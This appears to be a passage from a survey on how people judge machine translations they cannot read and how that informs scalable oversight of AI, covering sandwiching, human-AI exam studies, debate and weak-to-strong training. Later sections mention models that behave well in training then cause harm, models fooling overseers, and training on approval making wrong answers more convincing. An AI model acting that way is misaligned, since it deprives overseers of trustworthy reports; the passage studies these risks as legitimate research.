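Surprisingly, the first row shows that visitors with no Spanish did not rate the clumsy translations significantly lower than the accurate ones. Errors like "children's bros" look odd even to someone with no Spanish, and native English speakers had noticed these errors when the researchers checked the sentences beforehand. Xiao and colleagues conclude that visitors with no Spanish couldn't perceive errors of any type. The evidence for this is limited, because the 63 visitors in this group were divided among three types of error, about 21 for each, and each saw only two wrong translations. The group with some Spanish was more than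 five times as large, so a difference of the same size would have been much easier to detect there. The chats suggest another explanation, that visitors who saw an odd English sentence may have assumed the Spanish was odd too.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the visitors' reliance on poor translations to a lack of alternatives rather than excessive faith in the software. Visitors with less Spanish were less confident in their choices, but the type of error did not significantly affect confidence. They were unsure but could not judge whether a particular sentence was wrong. After losing points to harmful errors, visitors were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but this didn't help those who couldn't read the Spanish.

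Visitors also had to choose one of the pictures, and could not consult a Spanish speaker or leave the question open. Since they had no better information, they reasonably chose the picture that matched the English. It would be just as reasonable for an overseer to rely on an AI system's report if they had to approve it by Friday and had no independent source.

The pilot's finding about trust also needs some revision after this experiment. At the end, visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.00 after harmless errors of meaning, 2.90 after harmful ones and 2.81 after clumsy wording. The first figure was significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Errors of meaning can therefore reduce trust when readers learn that they were harmed, though the differences here are small.

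These results come from single sentences with constructed errors. The researchers produced the errors by prompting language models and by altering the Spanish, for example with misspellings, because naturally occurring errors would not have suited the museum setting. One of the four sentences with a supposedly harmless error of meaning, "I listened to the babbles of a little baby", appears to be an accurate translation of its Spanish original. Participants were playing a game with nothing else at stake, and people who volunteer for research in a language museum may read more carefully than most. Spanish also shares many words with English, so a reader comparing a Korean message with its translation would have even fewer clues.

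### Learning from results

Unlike the museum visitors, participants in *Measuring Users’ Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) could reject a translation and ask for a better one, at a price. The study examined whether they learned when to do this. The 45 participants, recruited online, heard short passages in French and read English translations produced by Whisper, a speech recognition and translation system. Each passage came with a multiple-choice question, which a separate program answered from the English text so that the participants' general knowledge could not affect the result.

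For each sentence, the participant could accept the machine translation or replace it with a professional one. A correct answer earned 12 points, minus a deduction for each sentence replaced (three points in a four-sentence passage). A wrong answer lost the participant six points. The program always answered correctly when it had a professional translation of the whole passage, so a wrong answer meant that the participant had accepted a faulty sentence.

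Of the 16 questions, 11 had a translation error that would lead the program to a wrong answer. Under these rules, accepting everything would score −6 and replacing everything would score 0. If each passage had four sentences and at most one serious error, perfect play would score 159, and replacing two sentences at random every time would score about 30.

Han and colleagues grouped participants by their knowledge of French. The 13 with basic French averaged 38.5 points, the 18 with intermediate French 40.5, and the 14 fluent participants 57.0. All three groups scored well below perfect play, and the basic and intermediate groups scored not far above random replacement.

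Over the 16 questions, the points earned per question rose by about 0.20 with each new question for intermediate participants and by 0.16 for fluent ones, but did not rise for basic participants (a slope of −0.002). The program's answers to the basic group's questions became more accurate, by about 0.9 percentage points per question, but participants achieved this by replacing more sentences. Han and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to avoid the penalty for wrong answers. The basic group seems to have learned from its losses to trust the system less, but not which sentences to distrust.

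Someone overseeing a system that she cannot check directly can learn from bad results that it fails often, but to get better at deciding which outputs to approve, she has to connect the failures with something visible in the output. Participants learned most easily from incomplete or unnatural English, and from speech that was noisy or contained similar-sounding words. They had most trouble using the topic. Whisper did worse on sport than on science, and they could usually have identified the topic from the English alone, yet even the group fluent in French made little use of it.

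The evidence that basic participants cannot learn from results is only suggestive. Thirteen people is a small group, and Han and colleagues report significance tests for total scores but not for the slopes. They grouped participants by self-rated French, then moved some up or down according to how closely their judgements of translation quality matched an automatic score. This corrects for unreliable self-reports, but it also made people who were good at judging translations more likely to end up in a higher group. The link between French and skill at this game may therefore come partly from the sorting.

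The basic group included people who had rated their French as high as the third point on a five-point scale. Readers with no French at all might well have done worse, but the experiment did not test them separately. More than two-thirds of the passages contained an error that mattered, a far higher rate than most users of a good translation app would encounter. When errors are rare, users have fewer bad results to learn from, and a long run of good ones may encourage them to stop checking.

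Han and colleagues also tested two aids. Some participants saw a written transcript of the French, and others saw highlights on the parts of the English that an automatic quality model had marked as errors. The average scores follow, with the number of people in brackets.

| Aid | Basic French | Intermediate French | Fluent French | Accuracy, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 (5) | 30.0 (5) | 71.0 (5) | 64.6% |
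| Transcript | 34.0 (4) | 56.7 (6) | 54.2 (5) | 68.0% |
| Marked errors | 41.8 (4) | 34.1 (7) | 43.0 (4) | 70.0% |

The transcript significantly raised the scores of intermediate participants, who could read enough French to spot Whisper's transcription errors. Fluent participants with a transcript scored lower than those without one, and Han and colleagues suggest that they may have listened less carefully. With only five people in each of those groups, chance explains the difference at least as well. Basic participants did slightly worse with the transcript, as one would expect if they could make little use of a French text, but this comparison also involved only a handful of people.

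Participants gave the most correct answers when errors were highlighted, but their average score was the lowest, 38.5 compared with 46.9 with no aid. They often replaced any sentence containing a highlight, even if its errors did not affect the answer, instead of deciding for themselves which errors mattered. The highlights were better than a real user could expect, because the model made them by comparing the translation with an accurate English version of the passage, which a real user would not have.

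## Experiments on aids for checking a translation

The aids a monolingual user could have in practice must work from only the original and the machine's output, unlike the highlights in the French listening game. Some of these aids assess the translation, while others give the user something in her own language to compare and let her judge.

### How the aids work

Quality estimation software takes in the original and its translation and produces a score, usually with a model trained on human ratings of earlier translations. COMET-QE, for example, produces a number between −1 and 1, and anything above zero means better than average. Most people learn very little from a score of 0.08, so Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, turned the numbers into three labels. The best was "The meaning of the translation is consistent with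 the source", and the worst was a warning that significant parts were missing. A bilingual doctor judged 125 sentences to help them set the cutoffs between labels.

Error highlights come from similar software. A model called xCOMET marks the words it classes as wrong in the output and grades them as minor, major or critical. An outbound user sees coloured words in a language she can't read.

A written explanation comes from a large language model that is given the original and its translation and asked to assess the translation in a few sentences. The model does much the same job as the AI critics that some researchers provide to overseers.

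With backtranslation, the outbound user has to spot the differences that matter herself. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes a four-step method intended to make those differences easier to see.

1. A language model lists the separate facts in the original, and a second program discards any that the original does not support.
2. Another language model writes questions about those facts.
3. The same model answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation.
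4. The user compares the two sets of answers, side by side in a table.

Suppose the tenant in Kraków writes, "The leak started on Monday and I have turned the boiler off." The questions might be "When did the leak start?" and "What has the tenant done to the boiler?" If "off" has become "on" in the Polish message, the table should show "turned it off" next to "turned it on". She could have found everything in the table by reading the backtranslation, but the table shows her the disagreement directly.

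The same method can also produce a score. With *N* questions, the score is

(1/*N*) Σ *D*(*A*<sub>original</sub>, *A*<sub>back</sub>),

where *D* measures the similarity of the two answers to a question, for example by the words they share. Ki and colleagues tried this on two sets of translations. For the first, they had GPT-4o plant one error at a time in professional translations of COVID-19 material. The score averaged 0.815 when the error was a misspelling and 0.496 when it changed the meaning of a phrase. The second set contained errors that translation systems had really made in biomedical texts, and here the score only fell from 0.736 for the mildest class of error to 0.688 for critical ones. The classes are not the same in the two sets, but the method seems to separate planted errors much better than natural ones.

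Ki and colleagues also simulated decisions on the second set, with a program that accepted or rejected each translation according to its AskQE score. The program's decisions matched those of professional translators 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for a score based on directly comparing the original with its backtranslation. With a different measure of similarity, AskQE's match rate was only 63.77%. The method also had trouble with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small".

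### Deciding whether to share a translation

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, the same three researchers then tested the aids on people. They recruited 73 people in the United States who were fluent in English and knew little or no Spanish, and excluded one who failed both attention checks. Participants imagined having a Spanish-speaking neighbour who needed official COVID-19 guidance. For each of 20 items, they read an English sentence with a Spanish translation and decided whether to share the translation as it was or have a bilingual person review it first. They then saw the item again with one of four aids and could change their decision. Each participant had the same aid for all 20 items.

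Ten of the translations were good and ten were bad. Five of the good ones had harmless flaws, such as a synonym or a misspelling. Nine of the bad ones contained critical errors, most often a phrase with an altered meaning.

The table below gives the share of right decisions before and after participants saw the aid, then the share afterwards for good and bad translations separately. The last column gives the share of all decisions that changed from right to wrong.

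| Aid | Right before | Right after | Right on good ones, after | Right on bad ones, after | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% | 10.0% |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% | 7.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% | 7.8% |

Half of the items were bad, so random guessing would have been right half the time. Every aid except the highlights improved decisions by a statistically significant amount. The highlights probably failed because participants could not read the highlighted words. One participant complained that it was pointless to learn that a word was wrong without learning what it meant.

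The researchers call any change from a right to a wrong decision over-reliance, and it was most common with the written explanations. The appendix shows that in 31 of the 48 such changes in that group, participants held back a good translation they had first been willing to share. In the other 17, they decided to share a bad translation they had first flagged. Participants still rated the explanations as helpful as the backtranslations and the question tables. One wrote, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish."

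Participants were better at recognising good translations than bad ones with every aid, though the gap was small with the explanations. They would have shared 49% of the bad translations without help, and still 31% with the question table.

The ranking of the aids is less certain than it looks, partly because only 18 people used each one. The tests comparing the groups also seem to treat the 360 decisions in each group as independent, although each person made 20 of them. The wider confidence intervals in the appendix overlap, running from 68.3% to 84.7% for the question table and from 63.1% to 75.6% for the explanations. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without an aid, and a second look alone may improve decisions a little.

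The errors were also synthetic. GPT-4o had introduced them into professional translations, so participants were mostly judging good human translations into Spanish with one error. A real system's bad translation may have several errors, which could make it easier to catch, or a single error that follows naturally from an ambiguity in the original, which could make it harder.

Bilingual people did not always agree on which translations were safe to share either. Five of them judged 40 candidate items with moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.449, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers kept the 20 clearest items. All five annotators agreed on the good translations, but on average one in five would have shared a bad one. Participants with the question table shared bad translations 31% of the time, which is not much worse, although this comparison rests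 on only ten sentences and on labels from the same annotators.

### If one translation in twenty is bad

With a good system, usually fewer than half of the translations will be bad. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Google Translate, translating hospital discharge instructions, made potentially harmful errors in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 translations are bad. If people accept and reject translations at the same rates as in the experiment, users of the question table will share about 16 of the 50 bad translations (31.3%) and hold back about 144 of the 950 good ones (15.2%).

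| Aid | Bad ones shared (of 50) | Good ones held back (of 950) | Share of shared translations that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check at all | 50 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Own judgement, no aid | 25 | 254 | 96.6% |
| Error highlights | 23 | 235 | 96.9% |
| Written explanation | 16 | 276 | 97.7% |
| Backtranslation | 19 | 185 | 97.6% |
| Question table | 16 | 144 | 98.1% |

The row without an aid pools all participants. Those who received the question table were already better than average, and at their own earlier rates they would have shared 23 bad translations and held back 212 good ones. The fairest estimate is therefore that people with the question table share about seven fewer bad translations out of 50 and about 68 more good ones.

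With the explanations, users stop as many bad translations as with the table, but they hold back almost twice as many good ones. This difference looks small in a study with equal numbers of good and bad items, but it grows when good translations outnumber bad ones by nineteen to one.

Someone who shared every translation without checking would be right 95% of the time, while someone using the question table would be right only 84% of the time. The table stops 34 bad translations but delays 144 good ones, so using it still makes sense if sharing a bad translation does more than about four times as much harm as holding back a good one. Medical advice probably meets that condition, but a message about a late parcel may not.

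In the experiment, holding a translation back meant sending it to a bilingual reviewer. With the table, the reviewer would receive about 179 translations, 34 of them bad. Without an aid, she would receive 279, 25 of them bad. The table therefore makes better use of the reviewer's time, but about a third of the bad translations would still go unreviewed.

These figures assume that people behave the same way when bad translations are rare. If a long run of good ones made them less suspicious, they would hold back fewer good translations and share more of the bad ones.

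### Doctors and discharge instructions

Two earlier experiments reached less favourable conclusions about backtranslation. Mehandru and colleagues recruited 65 doctors who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, with Chinese versions by Google Translate. The team deliberately included sentences that were likely to be mistranslated. Three bilingual doctors judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and rated nine as posing a moderate, high or life-threatening risk.

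The doctors first decided without an aid whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They then judged the same sentences again, 30 doctors with a quality label and 35 with a backtranslation. The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy, which adds points for right decisions and subtracts them for wrong ones, in proportion to the doctor's confidence. It rose significantly with the quality labels, from 11.2 to 19.6. With backtranslation it rose from 7.9 to 8.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

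The results for individual sentences look different. The table gives the share of doctors who made the right decision.

| Content of the sentence | Risk from the Chinese translation | With backtranslation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Take two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
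| Resume epilepsy drugs, plus a week of clonazepam | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Doctors with a backtranslation caught most of the dangerous errors, but their overall score did not improve, because they were worse than the doctors with quality labels at recognising adequate translations. Neither aid helped much with the sentence about painkillers. Afterwards, the doctors with quality labels reported more confidence in their aid (2.6 out of 5) than the other group did in the system that produced the backtranslations (1.6), even though the labels missed more of the dangerous errors.

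The 2025 experiment supports the finding that backtranslation exposes errors, but there it also helped people recognise good translations. One possible reason is the quality of the translation back into English. One of the English sentences told a patient that he was in the hospital because he had lost consciousness after getting an IV. It came back from Chinese as "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." The Chinese marks the loss of consciousness as completed, so the return translation must have introduced the present tense. A doctor who reads no Chinese can't know that, and may reasonably reject an acceptable translation. Google Translate's Spanish may have been translated back more accurately.

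The two studies' results also seem to conflict on quality estimation, which helped the doctors but not the people shown highlights. But the doctors received a verdict in English, while the highlights marked Spanish words. In the 2023 survey, the doctors said they most wanted a plain verdict on whether a translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and error categories suited to medicine. The later result suggests that showing outbound users where the errors are helps them little unless they are also told what the wrong words mean.

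### Confidence without better translations

Zouhar and colleagues published the older of the two experiments in 2021. The 52 participants saw screenshots of web forms and wrote a message in English for each, such as a special request to a hotel. They watched a system translate the message into Czech or Estonian and could reword the English as often as they liked. They then submitted it and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Native speakers later rated the results.

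When participants could see a backtranslation, their confidence was about 0.6 points higher, but the translations were not significantly better. Across the experiment, the correlation between confidence and quality was only 0.14. Participants were about as confident in a fast Czech system as in a slower one that produced better translations, and the researchers suggest that the speed may have reassured them.

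The records of participants' rewording suggest why quality changed so little. In about three attempts in ten, a participant had tried another complete wording first, so the researchers could compare it with the final one. With backtranslation as the only aid, the final translation matched the participant's English better than the earlier one had, by 0.33 points out of 5. But the English itself had moved 0.24 points further from the message on the form. People had found wording that the system could translate more faithfully, and lost some of the message on the way. (The researchers note that raters may have counted any rewording as a change of meaning.)

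Sometimes the rewording worked. "I teach my son English" became a Czech sentence about an Englishman, and adding the word "language" fixed it. Another participant changed "has expired" to "is out of date" in a question about an ID, and the Czech translation got worse.

The 2025 study is compatible with these results because its participants only decided whether to share the text and could not change it. Backtranslation may help people make that decision even if it does not help them write better text. The study also gives less reason to worry about unfounded confidence. Confidence-weighted accuracy rose from 0.188 to 0.388 with backtranslation, which would not happen if people simply became surer of their mistakes. The Czech and Estonian translations were mostly good to begin with, averaging 4.19 out of 5, so any aid had little room to improve them.

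### When the aid makes the same mistake

An aid can only help with errors that it shows. If a user relies on it completely and rejects a translation whenever it reveals a problem, she will still accept every bad translation in which it reveals nothing. If those make up 20% of the bad translations, better training or more care can't lower that figure, because the aid gives her no reason to reject them.

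In the study of doctors, the quality estimation system gave its best label to four of the 13 inadequate translations, and to two of the nine that could cause harm. Mehandru and colleagues point out that backtranslation can also hide errors, when the return translation repairs them. This is more likely when the same system translates in both directions, as Google Translate did in that study, since it may treat its own odd phrase as the normal way to express the original idea.

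Backtranslating with a different system does not always reveal an error. Suppose the tenant in Kraków writes, "There is a nail in the bathroom floor." Polish has different words for a metal nail (*gwóźdź*) and a fingernail (*paznokieć*). If the app picks *paznokieć*, the landlord will be puzzled, but the backtranslation may well match the original sentence, because "nail" is a correct translation of *paznokieć*. A question table would miss the error too, since the answer to "What is in the bathroom floor?" would be "a nail" in both columns. A Polish speaker who knew English would see the error immediately.

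Ki and colleagues assume that with a good translation system, backtranslation is unlikely to mask errors. At worst, they expect it to add new ones, which would make users too cautious. The doctors' experience with the return translation from Chinese fits the second expectation. The evidence that backtranslation is unlikely to mask errors is weaker, because GPT-4o planted the errors in the human experiment and Google Translate, which did the backtranslation, was not especially likely to make the same ones. An ordinary user who presses the button to reverse a translation is relying on the system that made the error. The small differences in AskQE's scores on natural errors are what one would expect if backtranslation hides more of those, though natural errors may also be subtler.

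An aid can also miss errors because it depends on the translation system's own confidence. Zouhar and colleagues built their highlights from the probabilities that the translation system had assigned to its own words. Such highlights can catch words the system was unsure of, but not confident mistakes. Their detector was poor at finding bad words, scoring between 0.14 and 0.37 on F1, which combines the share of bad words found with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The score was lowest for the best Czech system, perhaps because it made so few errors for the detector to learn from. The researchers add that these probabilities may not reveal critical mistakes such as wrong numbers and names.

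None of these experiments tested asking a chatbot to check its own translation, which is probably the least independent aid. The explanations in the 2025 study came from Llama 3, which had produced neither the translations nor the errors.

### Aids for people who cannot read the original

All of these results concern outbound users. *Should I Share this Translation?* ends by considering how the aids would have to change for inbound users. Highlights would still appear on the output, but inbound users would understand the marked words, so the poor result for highlights may not apply to them. A language model would have to write its explanations in the user's language. Backtranslation would not be suitable, because it would give inbound users another text in the language they can't read.

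An inbound reader could translate that text into English to get a second version, but this would not help much. Suppose the app wrongly tells the tenant that she can use the boiler. If she translates this English sentence into Polish and back, a good system will return the same sentence. The second version repeats the mistake because it is made from the first, not from the landlord's Polish message.

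For the question table, the three researchers propose taking one set of answers from the output and the other from a separate translation of the original into the reader's language, which in effect compares two translations.

Another option is to show the reader the original. Mao, Shi and colleagues (*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, 2026) showed 306 participants a source text next to one of two outputs. A language model had written one to be easy to read, and the researchers had revised the other to keep more of the source. Participants rated the more faithful output higher when the source was a simple story, but their ratings did not reliably differ when it was complex literary or philosophical prose. The study did not test an aid, and it asked for a single overall rating of quality, where more specific questions might have helped. But it shows that having the source on screen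 does not guarantee people will notice what an output has left out.

Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, tested an aid for inbound readers with 26 analysts from a US intelligence agency who knew little or no Persian. Part of such analysts' job is to read machine translations and decide which documents deserve a human translator. In the experiment, they read English translations of Persian comments on news articles and marked the comments that expressed opinions about the war in Ukraine or about Hezbollah and ISIS. Twelve analysts saw the output of one neural translation system and 14 saw the output of two. For half of the tasks, every analyst also saw a translation from an older, rule-based system, which translates almost word for word.

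The second neural translation multiplied the odds of a correct decision about relevance by 2.26. An analyst who would have been right 75% of the time with one translation would be right about 87% of the time with two. Adding the rule-based translation instead would bring the same analyst to about 82%, and it also helped analysts identify who a comment was about. Adding both gave about 84%, no better than the second neural translation alone. Analysts were more confident with two neural translations, and their confidence was still a good guide to whether they were right, unlike the confidence of the people writing Czech and Estonian messages.

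If two fluent translations disagreed, at least one had to be wrong, and the analyst knew where to be careful. If two clumsy translations agreed, she had more reason to believe them. Martindale and Carpuat chose neural systems trained on substantially different data because they expected such systems to be less likely to invent the same false content.

They did not test how often the two systems shared an error, and their choice of material probably made the second translation look more useful than it would normally be. For Ukraine, they kept only threads where an automatic tool had found a different sentiment in the two translations of at least one comment. They also made sure each set of about 15 comments included at least two where the first system was misleading and the second was better. As a result, comments where both systems made the same mistake were probably rarer than in an analyst's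 ordinary work.

Judging whether a comment was for or against its subject requires a closer understanding of the text, and neither kind of extra translation significantly improved the analysts' judgements. With one translation, they were right about 70% of the time. Martindale and Carpuat recommend showing analysts two translations when sorting documents, but would keep the existing rule that nobody reports what a document says until someone who reads the language has checked it.

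## Experiments that place a model between novices and experts

The doctors and intelligence analysts in these experiments made decisions about texts they could not fully read, and the researchers scored those decisions against the judgement of people who knew both languages. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed using a similar setup to study the oversight of AI in general.

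### Cotra's proposal

Her main example was health advice from the language model GPT-3. She suspected it had learned enough from medical text to give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it had been trained only to continue text, so someone who asked about a symptom would get an imitation of a random internet user. She wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell when they had it.

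She limited the question to what she called fuzzy tasks, for which nobody can write a simple rule that scores the result. The board game Go is not a fuzzy task. The program AlphaGo Zero plays it better than any person, and top players might not even recognise its best moves as good, but its developers could train it on wins and losses without asking players to judge the moves.

In her coding example, a sandwiching study of such a task would run like this:

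1. Software engineers train a model to write short programs, using their own demonstrations and feedback.
2. People who can't program try to get the model to the same standard without the engineers' help.
3. The researchers compare the two results.

For step 2, Cotra suggested training other models to explain technical terms or to find and summarise relevant papers. The non-experts could also split a problem among many people, or ask the model to justify its work in terms they understand. The method should not depend on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject. A commenter insisted that no expert data should enter the training at all, and Cotra agreed. A method that needs even a little expert help can't be used when no experts are available.

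Others added that a study cannot show a better method helps if a model simply trained on the non-experts' ratings already matches the experts. Instead of finding people who lack the skill, researchers can let the model read a whole paper but show people only the abstract, then score the answers against those of people who read all of it. A person with only the abstract is in much the same position as an inbound user.

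Once a model outperforms every expert, nobody is left to do step 1. Cotra thought that methods that had worked in several subjects and for people of several skill levels would have a good chance of still working when a model went from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. She also proposed a test for that stage, using stock picking as an example. Researchers would give professional analysts and ordinary people the same aids and have each group train a model. If the aids were good enough, the two models should behave alike, because the analysts' own expertise would no longer matter.

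### Objections from MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment, commented on a draft. Yudkowsky was more favourable than Cotra had expected, while Hubinger began by calling the work less valuable than other research people could do. Both disagreed with her about what people would learn from the experiments.

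Hubinger expected people trying to make a model useful at a particular task to spend most of their time on engineering specific to that task. He preferred to ask researchers directly for models that give honest answers to the best of their ability. Cotra replied that a call for honesty would attract work on errors that people can already notice, and that the interesting cases are those where the model is better than the people judging it. She valued usefulness mainly as a sign that researchers had picked a hard enough task. Hubinger said this made him more convinced, though he still worried about "useless product engineering".

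Yudkowsky's main concern was that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking. He wanted researchers to find its medical knowledge inside the model and get the model to apply it, and he saw sandwiching as a different project. But he thought sandwiching raised the important question of how people can safely use a system that is better than they are at finding inputs, when some inputs fool them. Researchers could try to build a system that did not fool people who are easy to fool, then ask people who are harder to fool whether they had succeeded. He added that this check would work only if they did not try too many times or use too capable a system. Cotra answered that there was room for both kinds of work. She had emphasised the overseers' problem because it was concrete and progress on it was easy to measure.

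Yudkowsky was more critical of the step from sandwiching to superhuman models. A method might work in an experiment because the model could not yet represent human psychology in detail, because it had not searched very hard for answers that people would accept, or because the test cases resembled the training cases. A more capable system might break any of these conditions. He wanted researchers to list the conditions in their experiment that might have been necessary for the method to work, and not to announce that they had solved the problem.

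Cotra also conceded in the published post that her projects did not directly address the risk that a model would behave well during training because it knew it was being trained, and then cause harm once it was free to. She thought that few other lines of research addressed this directly either, and that smaller versions of the behaviour would probably appear first, when researchers could still study them. Sandwiching therefore tests whether overseers can recognise good work, but it provides much less evidence about a system that is trying to mislead them.

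### Exams with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues were the first to test the proposal, running a simplified version in 2022 at the AI company Anthropic. Participants could talk to the model but not train it, and an answer key replaced the experts.

The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes, so they lacked time rather than knowledge. The assistant was a chat model that the team expected to make frequent mistakes. Five people worked on each task. They had 100 questions to answer with the assistant and then another 100 without it.

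| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On MMLU, the average person and the model were equally accurate when they worked separately, and 18 percentage points more accurate together. This closed about 55% of the gap between a person alone and the experts. On QuALITY, working together closed 63% of the gap. The expert figures are only approximate. The MMLU expert figure is the test makers' guess at how a committee of specialists would score.

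Participants developed their own methods of questioning the assistant. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and individual facts before mentioning the exam question, so that a wrong answer from the model would not influence them. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation, to see whether the answers were consistent. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer, then checked that the quotation was in the story.

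Participants who search for the quotation can compare the model's claim with the original, which monolingual users cannot do. Restarting the conversation shows only whether the model is inconsistent. If the model makes the same mistake each time, the wrong answer appears better supported. This may explain why voting raised the QuALITY score by nine points but the MMLU score by less than three, since four people who asked the same model about the same obscure fact would tend to make the same mistake. The groups were too small to rule out other explanations.

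The assistant also raised people's average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. On 84 MMLU questions, the vote was as certain as the scoring allowed, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because the participants knew too little about the subject to check them.

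The results exclude two of the ten participants, one in each group, who scored far higher than the others without help (84% and 89%) and also beat the model. Excluding them fits the design, since they were not really non-experts, but it makes it harder to see when an assistant fails to help. The participants also saw the right answer after each question, which no overseer of a superhuman system could. Their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves, so they probably learned little about the questions from the answers, though they could see which ways of using the assistant worked. The researchers did not think their results justified using the method on more capable systems.

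### One adviser or two

The assistant in that experiment was trying to help, whereas in debate, the scalable oversight method that Christiano doubted would work for Klingon, one of the two models has to argue for a wrong answer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) cite earlier studies showing that judges can become more accurate by interacting with a stronger model. By 2022, work with AI critics, which point out flaws for a human evaluator to consider, had also suggested that models can help people with difficult tasks.

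Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people who already held strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, including one about whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each judge first said whether the claim was true and how confident they were, then questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser over three rounds, and answered again. The adviser argued for a side chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. The advisers and debaters were all copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources.

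Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after conversations with the single adviser. Among judges who accepted the consensus, the adviser reduced accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%. Sceptical judges improved under both methods, and the difference between the methods (69.0% against 64.3%) was not statistically significant.

In the detailed results, judges ended up agreeing with the single adviser in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. These are the *a* and *b* of the first section's formula. If an adviser is right half the time, a judge's agreement raises the chance that it is right only from 50% to 57%. When a wrong adviser contradicted a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge switched in about half of the sessions. The judges had formed their own view before hearing any advice, while a reader of a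 translation often has nothing to compare it with.

Debate helps because an opponent who has read the same sources can challenge a false argument. Judges who accepted the consensus switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with the adviser. The judges were in a similar position to the analysts who saw two translations of the same Persian comment, except that debaters have to disagree, while two translation systems may make the same mistake.

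But even after three rounds of debate, judges got three answers in ten wrong and remained overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. It was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with the adviser. Someone who always declared 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges' confidence after debates was only slightly more informative than a constant 50%. The study compared only these two methods, so it doesn't show whether judges would have done as well by reading the sources themselves for the same time, about 11 minutes.

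Rahman and colleagues also had AI models act as judges. Models given the background and beliefs of particular people were right 78.5% of the time after debates, more often than the human judges. Such models may be useful, but someone still has to decide whether to trust them. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, notes in its related-work section that the benefits of combining people with AI have varied greatly between tasks.

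### Training on the overseer's approval

None of these human studies trained the model on the participants' decisions, so the assistant in the exam experiment and the debaters in the COVID-19 experiment stayed the same throughout. Christiano's worry about Klingon concerns what happens when the overseer's approval becomes the training signal, which an experiment with a fixed model cannot test.

In 2024 Wen and co-authors reported that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. This raises *b* in the formula, and the model may not be right any more often. Approval is then weaker evidence that an answer is right after training, even if the same people give it with the same care.

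People using an oversight method could therefore catch most of a fixed model's errors in a test, but miss more after the developer trains the model on their verdicts. To detect this, the developer would have to measure people's error rates again after training, using questions with known answers.

### Weaker models as overseers

Experiments with people are slow, and people do not scale up or down in ability as models do. Some researchers have therefore replaced the human overseer with a weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked with language models from the GPT-4 family at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how far the larger model had outgrown its teacher:

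performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the large model would reach 90% if trained on correct answers. If it reaches 75% when trained on the teacher's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. If it copied all the teacher's mistakes, it would reach only 60% and recover none of the gap.

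On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier. Adding a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its own confident predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. The approach assumes, as Christiano did about his Klingon model, that the strong model can already do the task and the weak teacher only has to bring out that ability.

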